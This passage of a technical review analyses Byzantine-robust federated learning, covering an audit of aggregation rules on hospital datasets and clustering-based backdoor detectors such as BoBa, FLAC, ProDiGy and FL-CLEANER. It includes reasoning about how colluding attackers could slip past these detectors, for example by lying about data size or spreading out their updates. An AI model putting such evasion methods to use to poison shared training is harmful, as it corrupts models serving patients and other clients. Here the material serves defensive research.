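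The server also averages every infuser without checking it, so an attacker could try to spoil the adapted images for everyone instead of planting a backdoor. Training on the original images might limit the damage, but the paper's eight attacks are all backdoors, so they don't test this.

DoBlock also has practical drawbacks. The system must know how many sources there are and which one each client belongs to, which clustering detectors have to estimate. This requirement may be optional, since removing the source estimate lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points on Digits and 1.1 on PACS. The lack of a shared classifier is a more basic problem, because a new client with no labelled images would receive an infuser but no classifier to identify what its images show. Accuracy also fell when Tan and colleagues divided the data among more clients, because each private classifier then had fewer training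 examples.

*Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning* (2026) has clients share more than style but less than a complete model, by learning a common representation of the data. It compares this with training one common model by robust averaging. Its tests include the single-writer version of the handwriting data under the mimic attack, with five attackers per round. The paper finds that requiring one common model limits how well robust training can work when honest clients differ, and that sharing a representation helps under two averaging rules and two attacks.

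## Hospitals: a majority of clients or a majority of patients

Most of the experiments so far had between ten and 200 clients. Groups of hospitals that train a model together are usually much smaller, and one hospital may have more patients than all the others combined. An honest majority can then mean either most of the hospitals or the hospitals that together have most of the patients.

Adnan Malkani studies this problem in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (November 2026), an audit of eight rules for combining updates. "Byzantine" describes participants that may send anything. The rules discount outliers directly instead of clustering clients, so the audit bears on the honest-majority assumption rather than on any particular clustering detector.

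### Three medical datasets

The data come from a collection that Cyffers, Grimberg and colleagues (2022), in *FLamby*, assembled to replace artificial partitions with real ones. None of its seven datasets has more than six clients. Malkani used three of them:

| Dataset | Clients | Largest share of training data | Smallest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 4 hospitals | Cleveland, 40.9% | Switzerland, 6.2% (30 patients) |
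| Breast cancer | 6 regions | US Northeast, 28.6% | Canada, 4.6% (40 patients) |
| Skin images | 6 imaging sites | Barcelona, 53.4% | Vienna, oldest-style camera, 1.9% (351 images) |

The heart model predicts whether a patient has heart disease. The breast cancer model ranks patients by risk of death, and its score is the share of comparable patient pairs it puts in the right order. The skin model distinguishes eight kinds of lesion. Its score is the average accuracy over the eight classes, so random guessing gets 12.5%.

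The audit covers eight rules: plain averaging, the median of each parameter, the trimmed mean, the geometric median, Krum, Multi-Krum, centred clipping and Bulyan. Centred clipping comes from *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020). Bulyan uses Krum to choose candidates, then averages them without the extreme values.

Malkani made each client the attacker in turn, then each pair of clients. With so few hospitals, choosing attackers at random would have hidden how much the results depend on which hospital attacks.

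### Too few clients for Krum

Krum's guarantee requires n ≥ 2f + 3, where n is the number of clients and f is the number of attackers the server allows for. Krum scores each update by its squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, 2017). Up to f of those neighbours can be attackers, so an honest client has at least n − 2f − 2 honest neighbours, and the proof requires this number to be at least one.

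| Clients | Attackers allowed for | Neighbours in the score | Honest neighbours guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 7 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

With five clients, two of them attackers, Krum scores each update by its distance to a single nearest neighbour, so two attackers who send the same update both score zero. Krum then picks their update wherever it lies, unless two honest updates are also identical. An attack can still fail when n is too small, but the server no longer has a guarantee. A large enough n is not sufficient either, because the proof also assumes that honest updates come from the same distribution, and hospitals with different patients break that assumption.

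Bulyan needs at least 4f + 3 clients to tolerate f attackers, so even a single attacker requires seven clients, more than any dataset in the collection has. The trimmed mean remains usable with four clients, but it drops the highest and lowest values and averages the middle two, which makes it the same as the median. Bucketing, a remedy that first averages updates in small groups, would leave only two buckets, and one attacker could corrupt half of them.

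For the four heart hospitals, that leaves the median, the geometric median and centred clipping. If two of the four attack, half of the clients are dishonest and no rule has a guarantee.

### Weighting by data moves the majority

Servers often give more weight to clients with more data, whose updates tend to be less noisy. When all clients were honest, this weighting raised plain averaging's score by 3.4 points on the heart data, 0.6 on breast cancer and 5.2 on the skin images. A server can use the same weights in a robust rule, but the rule then depends on honest clients holding a majority of the data.

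To find the weighted median of a parameter, the server sorts the clients' values and moves up the list until it has passed half of the total weight. Barcelona holds 53.4% of the skin images and the other clients hold 46.6%, so the server always stops at Barcelona's value. The weighted geometric median, which minimises the weighted total distance to the updates, also equals Barcelona's update, because moving a distance d away from that update adds 0.534d to the total and reduces the other clients' part of it by at most 0.466d.

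Both rules therefore return Barcelona's update in every round and ignore the other five clients. Malkani calls this a dictatorship. Replacing weighted averaging with the weighted median lowered the skin model's score from 54.8% to 48.9%, and its score at Vienna's largest site from 74.3% to 43.1%. The five ignored clients would have lost at most 0.7 points on their own patients by leaving the collaboration.

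The weighted median returns Barcelona's poisoned update if Barcelona attacks. If Barcelona is honest, any two of the other clients can attack without affecting the model, whereas the ordinary median loses an average of 6.6 points from the attacks alone.

Weighted centred clipping has the same weakness, although it doesn't copy Barcelona's update. Clipping limits the length of each client's pull, but an attacker with 53.4% of the weight still pulls harder than all the honest clients together.

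A large client also weakens the guarantee before it reaches one half. Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui (2019), in *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, limit how far attackers can move the geometric median. Take any reference point, such as the best possible update, and let θ be the attackers' share of the weight. As long as θ < 1/2, the result's distance from that point is at most

2(1 − θ)/(1 − 2θ)

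times the distance of the furthest honest update. The table applies this formula to an attack by the largest client in each dataset.

| Dataset | Equal weights | Weighted by data |
|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 3.0 | 6.5 |
| Breast cancer | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Skin images | 2.5 | No limit |

Weighting can also leave a client with no influence when no client has a majority of the patients. The four heart hospitals have 199, 172, 85 and 30 training patients, so half of the total is 243. Any two of the three larger hospitals have more than that, while Cleveland, the largest, and Switzerland, the smallest, together have only 229. The weighted median is therefore always the middle value among the three larger hospitals, whatever Switzerland sends. Malkani measured Switzerland's influence as exactly zero. By the same arithmetic, Long Beach with 85 patients has as much influence as Cleveland with 199.

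If Cleveland drops out, Hungary holds a 59.9% majority of the remaining data, so the weighted median returns Hungary's update.

### Counting clients has its own problem

Equal weights prevent the client with the most data from dominating the result, but they make the result depend on how clients are defined. Cyffers and colleagues divided the skin images by imaging system, and the Medical University of Vienna had used three systems over the years. Vienna therefore counts as three of the six clients, although it has only a third of the images. An intruder could control half of the clients by taking over Vienna's computers, or most of the data by taking over Barcelona's.

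Some theory requires the attackers' shares of the clients and of the data to both be small. *A Huber Loss Minimization Approach to Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (Zhao, Yu and Wan, 2023) defines the attackers' share as the larger of the two, which would be 50% for Vienna and 53.4% for Barcelona. The paper's error bound grows without limit as this share approaches one half, so it covers neither case.

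The server may not know the true data shares, because clients report their own dataset sizes and can lie, as Portnoy, Tirosh and Hendler (2020) point out in *Towards Federated Learning With Byzantine-Robust Client Weighting*. In their tests, one attacker who claimed to have ten million examples defeated even the weighted median and trimmed mean. They propose capping the weights. For the skin data, a cap of 5,778 images would reduce Barcelona's share to 40% and leave the other clients' weights unchanged. The cap lowers accuracy somewhat if the large client is honest. Malkani's experiments assume that all the reported sizes are true.

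### Which honest hospital loses influence

Malkani also ran the rules with no attacker, while the server still allowed for one. The table shows which client had the least influence when all clients had equal weights. A value of 1 means the client had its full share of influence, and 0.5 means half.

| Dataset | Median | Geometric median | Centred clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | Switzerland, 0.49 | Switzerland, 0.66 | Switzerland, 0.64 |
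| Breast cancer | US South, 0.64 | US West, 0.40 | US West, 0.87 |
| Skin images | Barcelona, 0.48 | Barcelona, 0.43 | Barcelona, 0.83 |

Under these rules, a client's influence fell as its distance from the consensus grew, as intended. The more interesting result is which clients were distant. The Swiss hospital is the smallest in its dataset and specialises in major heart disease, according to Cyffers and colleagues. Its updates could be unusual for either reason.

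In the other two datasets, larger institutions lost influence. The US West and South are the second- and third-largest breast cancer regions, and Barcelona has more images than the other skin clients combined. A client that looks unusual here can hold most of the data, unlike the demographic minorities in the census experiments.

Vienna's smallest site gained from this. Under the geometric median, it had about 1.6 times an equal share of influence, and accuracy on its own images rose from 76.6% to 91.3%. But the skin model's overall score fell from 49.6% to 44.2%.

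Krum produced the most extreme results because it uses only one update per round. On the breast cancer data, it chose Canada, which had 40 patients, in nearly three quarters of rounds, and the score fell from 82.0% with plain averaging to 69.0%. On the skin images, Krum never chose Barcelona, and the score fell to 23.2%.

The model does not always get worse when a hospital loses influence. On the heart data, the median halved the Swiss hospital's influence, but average accuracy rose from 70.9% to 72.8%, and accuracy at the worst-served hospital from 66.6% to 69.8%. Centred clipping did slightly better, and on the other two datasets it lowered accuracy by at most 0.2 points.

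### Separating lost data from attack damage

When a large hospital attacks, the model receives a poisoned update and no longer learns from that hospital's honest data. Even a perfect detector could prevent only the first of these harms.

To measure the two separately, Malkani compared three runs. In the clean run everyone is honest, in the control run one hospital is absent, and in the attacked run that hospital sends poisoned updates. The remaining hospitals train on the same examples in the same order in all three, apart from one attack that uses random noise. The total change is then

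attacked − clean = (control − clean) + (attacked − control)

The first bracket shows the effect of losing the hospital's data, and the second shows the damage from the attack. With the weighted median on the skin images, the score was 48.9% in the clean run. It fell by 11.4 points without Barcelona and by another 25.1 when Barcelona attacked, leaving 12.4%, about the same as guessing. With the ordinary median, the score fell by 11.3 points in total, of which 7.5 came from the missing data and only 3.8 from the attack.

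For the largest client in each dataset, the table lists both parts in percentage points, first the effect of missing data and then the damage from the attack.

| Rule | Heart, Cleveland | Breast cancer, Northeast | Skin, Barcelona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | −8.2 / −7.2 | −3.8 / −18.8 | −10.6 / −8.5 |
| Median | −19.1 / +0.3 | −4.4 / −3.6 | −7.5 / −3.8 |
| Weighted median | −4.5 / −4.3 | −4.7 / −7.9 | −11.4 / −25.1 |
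| Geometric median | −15.0 / −1.4 | −6.2 / −6.9 | −7.7 / −3.3 |
| Weighted geometric median | −5.3 / −9.0 | −2.5 / −14.5 | −14.6 / −19.5 |
| Centred clipping | −19.0 / −1.2 | −3.7 / −8.7 | −10.4 / −2.9 |
| Weighted centred clipping | −3.1 / −11.1 | −3.5 / −14.1 | −15.6 / −16.1 |
| Weighted trimmed mean | −20.6 / +6.0 | −1.8 / −6.9 | −12.1 / −3.0 |

Weighting made attacks much more damaging to the median, the geometric median and centred clipping, even on the breast cancer data, where the attacker had only 28.6% of the patients. The weighted trimmed mean avoided most of this increase on the skin images because it first removes extreme values, counting each client equally, and then weights only those that remain. Malkani recommends this order to anyone who wants to weight by data.

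The separation is imperfect, however. The weighted trimmed mean did 6.0 points better with Cleveland attacking than with Cleveland absent, though the attack itself can hardly have helped. This is probably because removing a client also changes how the rule works. With four clients, the trimmed mean averages two values per parameter, but with three it keeps only one. The median's 19.1-point loss without Cleveland probably includes a similar effect, since plain averaging lost only 8.2 points when Cleveland was absent.

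The defences look less effective on the heart data when results are averaged over all the possible attackers. With one attacker and equal weights, plain averaging reached 64.3% accuracy, the median 64.4%, the geometric median 64.1% and centred clipping 65.0%, so the defences made almost no difference. They did help on the other two datasets, where an attacker lowered accuracy by about 9 points under plain averaging and by 1.5 to 5.5 points under the robust rules.

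### An attack one standard deviation from the average

In one of the attacks, the attacker hides within the normal differences between hospitals by sending, for each parameter, the honest average minus one standard deviation of the honest values. The original attack, "A Little Is Enough", uses the number of clients to calculate how many standard deviations to subtract. With four or six clients and one attacker, its formula gives zero and the attacker sends the average itself, so Malkani fixed the number at one.

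On the heart data, this attack was the mildest on average. It lowered accuracy at the worst-served honest hospital by only 0.3 points under plain averaging, but by 9.5 points under the median and 8.6 under the geometric median.

The median can be more sensitive than the average to an attacker's value. Suppose three honest hospitals send 0, 3 and 4 for some parameter. Their average is 2.3 and their standard deviation is 1.7, so the attacker sends 0.6, one standard deviation below the average. This lowers the average by only 0.4, but it lowers the median from 3 to 1.8. With so few clients, the values near the middle can be far apart, so one plausible value can move the median a long way.

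### Few hospitals and few deaths

These results come from simple models. The heart and breast cancer models are linear, and for the skin images the clients trained only a linear layer on top of a fixed network already trained on photos. Attacks and missing hospitals might affect larger models differently.

Some of the results also depend on very few patients. The breast cancer test data contain 32 deaths, including four in the US South, two in Europe and one in Canada, so a single patient's outcome can change a region's score a lot. The Swiss hospital has only 16 test patients, and each one accounts for more than 6 percentage points of its accuracy. Repeating the training 20 times, as Malkani did for the single-attacker tests, does not reduce this uncertainty because the test patients stay the same.

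### What a clustering detector could infer

The audit did not include a clustering detector, so the following is an inference from its results. K-means with k = 2 can split four clients only three to one or two to two. An even split has no larger cluster to trust. In a three-to-one split, the lone client might be an attacker, or it might be a heart hospital with unusually ill patients.

FLAME would need a cluster of at least three of the four hospitals. If Cleveland attacked, an entirely honest cluster would have to contain all three other hospitals, including Switzerland. Cleveland could take Switzerland's place by sending an update closer to those of Hungary and Long Beach than Switzerland's is. With six clients, the cluster would need at least four members, so one attacker and two unusual honest clients would rule out an entirely honest cluster.

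Watching the clients for more rounds would not necessarily help. The Swiss hospital trains on the same 30 patients in every round, so even peculiarities due to chance would persist.

The server also cannot rely on dataset size to interpret an outlier. Zhao and colleagues argue that a small client far from the others may just have a noisy update, whereas a large one is probably an attacker. This makes sense when all clients draw their data from the same distribution. On the skin images, it would mean treating Barcelona as the probable attacker because it had the most data, even though it was honest.

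Different measures of distance can also single out different honest clients. When there was no attacker among the skin clients, the median gave the Barcelona client the least influence, but Multi-Krum excluded a practice in Queensland. A detector that had to flag one client could wrongly flag either.

With four or six updates, the server could still detect a gross fault, such as an update thousands of times longer than the rest. To judge a moderately unusual hospital, it would need other information, such as the hospital's speciality or labelled examples of similar patients.

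## Grouping clients by data before looking for attackers

The main fix for clustering detectors is to have the server group clients with similar data, then look for attackers only within each group. This allows for the possibility that several groups are honest. It also makes an unusual hospital easier to judge, because the server can compare it with others that treat similar patients.

Grouping clients by data can help the server find the attackers in the population of twenty clients. Suppose the server knows that the 4 attackers at (8,3) hold the same kind of data as the 7 honest clients at (10,0). The coordinate-wise median of this group of 11 is (10,0), and the attackers stand out because they are 3.6 away from it. The other 9 honest clients form a group without outliers. The server can then discard every attacker and keep every honest client.

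Grouping works only if the groups reflect the clients' data. If the server groups clients by their updates instead, the attackers can end up in a group of their own, where none of them is an outlier. The server therefore needs information about data that it cannot see. Microaggregation relied on clients to declare this information, which allowed attackers to lie. *BoBa* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) infers it from the updates.

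### Inferring a client's classes from its update

BoBa uses the last layer, where training raises the weights of the classes a client holds. For each class s, the server adds up the last-layer gradients and reverses the sign, which gives

uₛ = Σⱼ (yⱼₛ − pⱼₛ) oⱼ

Here yⱼₛ is 1 if example j has label s and 0 otherwise, pⱼₛ is the probability the model gives to class s, and oⱼ is the total activation entering the last layer. In the networks BoBa is designed for, oⱼ is never negative, so an example raises u only for its own class.

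Suppose an untrained model gives each of ten classes a probability of 0.1, and oⱼ is always 1. A client with 50 cat photos and 50 dog photos then has u = 40 for cats, 40 for dogs and −10 for every other class. BoBa records that a client has data from a class if u for that class exceeds a threshold.

In tests on three image datasets, these records were entirely correct except at the mildest level of skew tested, where they were 89% to 96% correct. Wang and colleagues then assumed perfect records in their other tests.

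A record of classes contains no information about feature or domain skew. A client with scanned digits and one with photographed house numbers would join the same groups, no matter how different their updates were.

The records also depend on updates that attackers control. A client that labels its poisoned images "bird" appears to hold birds, and an attacker can alter its last layer to appear to hold any class.

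### Votes within overlapping groups

BoBa has one group per class, and a client can belong to several. The server trims the groups so that they are about the same size and each client is in about the same number of them. In an example from the paper, 12 clients form ten groups of five to seven members, and each client is in five groups.

Within each group, the server finds every client's nearest neighbours, up to half the group size, and gives each neighbour one vote. It then adds up each client's votes from all the groups that client belongs to. Attackers who send identical updates gain less from voting than they would from a similarity score, because a vote counts the same however close the neighbour is.

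The server then weights each client by e raised to its number of votes, so a small difference in votes changes the weight a lot. If ten clients are each in five groups of five, they receive ten votes on average. A client with 13 votes gets about 20 times the weight of one with ten.

This penalizes honest clients with few classes. A client with a single class is in one group, where at most four others can vote for it, so its weight is at most e⁻⁶, or 0.25%, of the weight of a client with ten votes. BoBa can therefore leave an honest minority with almost no influence without formally discarding it. Wang and colleagues intend some of this effect, since they set the number of groups per client to screen out clients with far fewer classes than the rest.

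BoBa also ignores a client if it took part in the previous round and had below-median trust in that round. The tests sampled 10 of 50 clients per round, so about two clients in each round had also taken part in the previous one. BoBa would ignore about one of those two, whether or not there was an attack.

### BoBa's results

Five of the 50 clients were attackers. The table shows attack success on CIFAR-10 in percent. In the alternating attack, attackers also train their updates to stay close to honest ones, and in the copying attack they all send the same update trained this way. CONTRA is an earlier detector that treats clients as suspicious when their updates are too similar.

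| Attack | Plain averaging | Krum | FLTrust | CONTRA | BoBa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic backdoor | 96.0 | 100 | 30.9 | 37.9 | 0.3 |
| Alternating | 69.2 | 99.4 | 59.3 | 24.9 | 0.2 |
| Distributed backdoor | 17.8 | 40.6 | 21.6 | 35.4 | 0.9 |
| Copying | 62.7 | 88.0 | 57.4 | 56.0 | 0.4 |

Main-task accuracy under BoBa was 70% to 72%, slightly higher than with plain averaging. Attack success on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST was at most 0.1%.

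None of the compared defences is a clustering detector, but Wang and colleagues also tested the grouping itself by running the same voting with and without BoBa's groups. Grouping lowered attack success whether the server compared updates, hidden-layer activations or both. It also raised accuracy, except when the server used activations alone.

The skew in these tests was probably very mild. By default, 60% of the images were spread evenly across clients. The rest were sorted by label and cut into 1,000 pieces, and each client received 20. If the pieces were assigned at random, a class made up 10% of a client's images on average, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. Under Dir(0.5), with each of ten classes given the parameter 0.5, the standard deviation would be about 12 points.

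Wang and colleagues also varied the share of images that were sorted and found no upward trend in attack success. But even with every image sorted, the standard deviation would be only about 7 points. They did not test Dirichlet splits, feature skew or domain skew.

Each round also had few attackers, one on average. Only about 5% of rounds had three or more, the number needed to outvote the honest members of a group of five. In a separate test, BoBa worked well as long as attackers made up less than 30% of clients.

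### Every group needs its own honest majority

Grouping replaces one majority vote with many, and attackers need to win only some of them. Suppose 30 of 100 clients are attackers and the server forms ten random groups of ten. The chance that a given group contains at least five attackers is about 14%, so on average 1.4 of the ten groups lack an honest majority. The same calculation for other group sizes gives:

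| Group size | Number of groups | Chance of no honest majority | Expected groups without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 16% | 3.2 |
| 10 | 10 | 14% | 1.4 |
| 20 | 5 | 3% | 0.15 |

In a group that attackers dominate, the honest members become the outliers.

Attackers do better when they can choose their groups. If the 70 honest clients form ten groups of seven, the attackers can send seven members to each of four groups and equal the number of honest clients there. Small groups are the easiest targets. Four attackers would lose a vote among all 100 clients, but they can outvote a group of three hospitals that treat the same rare disease.

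The server no longer has to choose the number of clusters, but it does have to choose a group size. Larger groups are safer but mix different populations. If there are seven honest clients of each kind, a group of 20 with 14 honest members must include at least two kinds, so the server again faces two honest clusters and some attackers.

BoBa's overlapping groups ease this conflict when clients hold many classes, but they protect less as label skew increases. With 100 clients, each in five of ten groups, a group has 50 members on average, and 30 attackers spread at random would almost never make up half of it. If each client holds only one class, the average group has ten members. In rounds of ten clients, as in the paper's tests, it would have one, and many clients would have nobody to be compared with.

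Wang and colleagues tested attackers who appeared to hold every class. This did not help the attackers, because BoBa limits how many groups a client can join. Wang and colleagues did not test attackers who all join the group for one rare class.

*Byzantine-Robust Clustered Federated Learning* alternates between grouping clients and training. Within each group, the server uses the median or the trimmed mean to combine client updates. Regrouping can correct early mistakes, but each group still needs enough honest members.

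### Other substitutes for the single honest cluster

Other methods accept varied honest clients without inferring their classes. Alharbi (2025), in *Robust Federated Learning Framework for Defending Against Malicious Attacks*, describes RFCL, first published in 2023, which calculates several cluster centres. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, in *A Multi-Granularity Clustering Approach for Federated Backdoor Defense with the Adam Optimizer* (2025), cluster the clients twice in a method called FLAC. Ergisi, Maßny and Bitar (2025), in *PRODIGY*, reward closeness but penalise suspicious similarity. Ben Ghali, Coatrieux and Bellafqira (2025), in *FL-CLEANER*, start with the client that looks most trustworthy and spread trust to others. Each method replaces the single honest cluster with a different assumption:

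| Method | Assumption | What the server needs |
|---|---|---|
| BoBa | Most clients in each class's group are honest | A truthful signal of each client's classes |
| RFCL | The centres of honest clusters resemble one another | A minimum cluster size that suits the number of attackers |
| FLAC | Attackers are more alike than honest clients | Several attackers with similar updates |
| ProDiGy | Attackers are more alike than honest clients | The number of attackers |
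| FL-CLEANER | No large gap separates honest clients' scores | A few hundred representative images |
| EnCAgg | Unusual honest clients lie near a known honest cluster | At least two clients known to be honest |

### RFCL: several centres, but how many?

RFCL first compresses the clients' models with PCA and clusters them with HDBSCAN. It calculates a centre for each cluster, giving little or no weight to members that point away from the rest. It then picks the centres most similar to one another and averages them into the global model. Clients in the other clusters keep their own cluster's centre as their model.

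An honest group that RFCL does not pick therefore still has a usable model, although the global model does not learn from its data. Clients that HDBSCAN labels as noise belong to no cluster and have no influence on any model.

Among the twenty clients, the two closest centres are (10,0) and (8,3). If RFCL picked two centres by distance, it would combine the attackers with the smaller honest group. RFCL uses the angle between centres instead, but attackers can imitate the angle too.

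Alharbi tested RFCL with 30 clients, 3 to 18 of them attackers, and five attacks, mostly untargeted. RFCL generally had the lowest error in comparisons with five robust rules and plain averaging, at Dir(0.5) on three image datasets and at Dir(0.1) on Fashion-MNIST.

The settings make these results hard to interpret. With fewer than 12 attackers, Alharbi recommends a minimum cluster size of 18 to 24. Two clusters of that size do not fit into 30 clients, so RFCL can find only one and becomes a majority-cluster detector like FLAME. With 15 or 18 attackers, the recommended minimum is 9 to 12, which allows two or three clusters. The server would need to know the number of attackers to choose between these settings. A version that uses k-means also needs this number, since it sets k to the number of attackers plus five.

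Alharbi acknowledges that RFCL is sensitive to its settings and may struggle with extreme skew. RKD, a later method in the same thesis, goes back to trusting a single cluster, the one whose models are most similar to the current global model.

### Suspecting clients that are too alike

Like FoolsGold, FLAC assumes that attackers resemble one another more than honest clients do. The server links all clients in a minimum spanning tree, cuts the longest link and flags the tighter of the two clusters. It then runs DBSCAN and flags the cluster with the highest variance, unless all clients form one cluster. It discards every client flagged in either step, but skips the filter if this would remove more than half of the clients.

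Among the twenty clients, the longest link, 8.5, separates the 9 honest clients at the origin from the other 11. FLAC flags the 9 because their cluster is tighter. It then runs DBSCAN with a radius set at the 60th percentile of the distances between clients, which is also 8.5 here. This puts all twenty in one cluster, which FLAC treats as a sign that there is no attack. The paper does not make clear whether this result cancels the earlier flagging. If it does not, FLAC discards 9 honest clients and keeps all 4 attackers.

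In the paper's tests on eight time-series datasets, such as heart signals, FLAC rejected more than 90% of attackers. It also had the highest accuracy in eight of nine image tests. On CIFAR-10 with flipped labels, its accuracy was 88.4%, compared with 44.2% without a defence and 89.2% without an attack. But Yuan and colleagues report no attack success rates, so the tests do not show whether any backdoors survived.

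FLAC's clients also train with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter. Replacing Adam with ordinary gradient descent lowered average accuracy on the time series from 63.2% to 46.7%. Removing the spanning-tree step lowered it to 40.4%, and removing DBSCAN lowered it to 50.3%. Much of the method's performance therefore comes from the optimiser rather than from clustering.

*STAR-FL* (2026) also flags the more self-similar of two clusters. It does so because the smaller cluster may not contain the attackers, but the same is true of the more self-similar cluster.

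The BoBa paper provides an outside test of this assumption by evaluating CONTRA, which also relies on it. CONTRA let 25% to 56% of the attacks on CIFAR-10 succeed. The test may be unfair to CONTRA, however, because about three quarters of rounds contained at most one attacker, and a lone attacker has no other attacker to resemble.

### ProDiGy: close, but not too close

ProDiGy multiplies two scores. With N clients and an allowance for f attackers, the first score is high if a client is close to others, ignoring its f − 1 nearest and f furthest neighbours. Colluding attackers therefore gain little from being close to one another. The second score measures how varied the client's immediate neighbourhood is:

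dissimilarity = spread of the f nearest updates / length of their average

The f updates include the client's own. The server discards the f clients with the lowest products and weights the others by their products.

If f attackers send the same update, their neighbourhood has no spread, so their score is zero. This explains many of the results in the table below, which gives accuracy in percent when 30% of clients are attackers. CIFAR-10 was split among ten clients with Dir(0.1), and the FEMNIST test had 100 clients, each with one writer's characters. The two other robust rules use nearest-neighbour mixing.

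| Rule | CIFAR-10, A Little Is Enough | CIFAR-10, sign flipping | FEMNIST, A Little Is Enough | FEMNIST, sign flipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 23.6 | 64.0 | 4.0 | 87.3 |
| Geometric median | 12.1 | 51.3 | 4.9 | 81.0 |
| Centred clipping | 25.5 | 61.9 | 22.4 | 82.9 |
| ProDiGy | 57.2 | 46.7 | 87.5 | 79.2 |

In the A Little Is Enough attack, all attackers send the same update, and ProDiGy does far better than the other rules. In sign flipping, each attacker reverses its own honest update, so the attackers differ from one another as honest clients do, and ProDiGy does worse than plain averaging. Ergisi and colleagues note that when clients' data are strongly skewed, a reversed update can be closer to an honest update than another honest update is.

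Attackers could therefore add random variation to a shared update. Suppose the attackers and both honest groups in the population of twenty have the same small internal spread, and f = 4. Each attacker then scores about 1.4 times as high as an honest client at (10,0), so ProDiGy discards four of those seven honest clients and keeps every attacker. Ergisi and colleagues leave the best strategy for colluding attackers to future work.

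The server also has to estimate f. If there is no attack but f is set to 3, ProDiGy still discards three of ten honest clients in every round.

### FL-CLEANER: trust spreads until it meets a gap

In FL-CLEANER, the server has some images of its own. Before federated training begins, it trains a copy of the model on these images and records the activations in the model's layers. It then trains an autoencoder on the activations. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, usually well if the input resembles its training data and badly if not.

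In each round, the server runs its images through every client's model, subtracts the geometric median of the clients' activations and measures how badly the autoencoder rebuilds what is left. It sorts the clients by this error and trusts the one with the lowest. It then accepts the next client as long as the step up in error is at most

δ = 0.3 × (highest error − lowest error)

The method stops at the first larger gap between clients' errors and discards all remaining clients. Honest clients' errors can therefore vary widely, as long as no large gap separates them. Unlike k-means with k = 2, the method can also keep every client.

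Ben Ghali and colleagues tested FL-CLEANER on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with 100 clients, of which 30% were attackers and 50 took part in each round. The data had either Dir(1) label skew or two classes per client with unequal dataset sizes. With only 250 images at the server, FL-CLEANER caught every attacker in four kinds of untargeted attack and discarded no honest clients.

Without an attack, the method discarded fewer than 1% of honest clients. This is better evidence than most false positive rates, because rejecting even one of the 100 clients every time that client took part would have produced a rate of about 1%.

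The backdoor tests are weaker because they used only the Dir(1) data, which differ mildly between clients, and because two of the four attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time even without a defence. FL-CLEANER kept attack success at or below 0.3% in all four. FLAME also stopped both attacks on MNIST, but its models were only 10% and 17% accurate.

The gap rule may discard an honest client whose error is only slightly higher than the others'. Suppose nearly all honest clients have errors spread between 0.010 and 0.013 and one has 0.015. Then δ is 0.0015, and the server discards that client. With 50 clients in a round, other clients' errors will often fall in such a gap, but with six hospitals they may not.

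Attackers can also raise δ by widening the range of errors. If honest errors run from 0.010 to 0.013 and the attackers' errors are 0.050, δ is 0.012 and the server catches them. If one more attacker sends an extreme update with an error of 0.250, δ rises to 0.072, and the server discards only that update and accepts those from the other attackers. The paper tests each attack separately, so it does not cover this combination.

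The method also relies on the server's images being representative of the clients' images. Ben Ghali and colleagues took both from the same dataset. A server with only photographs might misjudge an honest client whose model was trained on sketches.

*EnCAgg* starts from clients known to be honest instead. It reduces the updates to two dimensions and finds the honest cluster with DBSCAN, using the distance between two known honest clients to set the radius. A neural network then generates artificial points around the cluster's edge, which can connect isolated honest clients to the cluster when the server clusters everyone again. These points can also connect attackers to it. Among the twenty clients, points spreading out from the honest group at (10,0) would reach the attackers, 3.6 away, before the other honest group, 10 away.

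### Tests by the designers and by others

The results above for BoBa, RFCL, FLAC, ProDiGy and FL-CLEANER all come from the methods' own designers, who chose the attacks, the data skew and the settings. The tests also differ too much to rank the methods. For example, BoBa's main tests had 10% attackers, FL-CLEANER's had 30%, and FLAC's measured only accuracy.

DeepSight, an earlier method, also tries to group clients with similar training data. In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, it was hardly better than Multi-Krum at stopping attacks when clients' data were skewed, even though Multi-Krum does not group clients.
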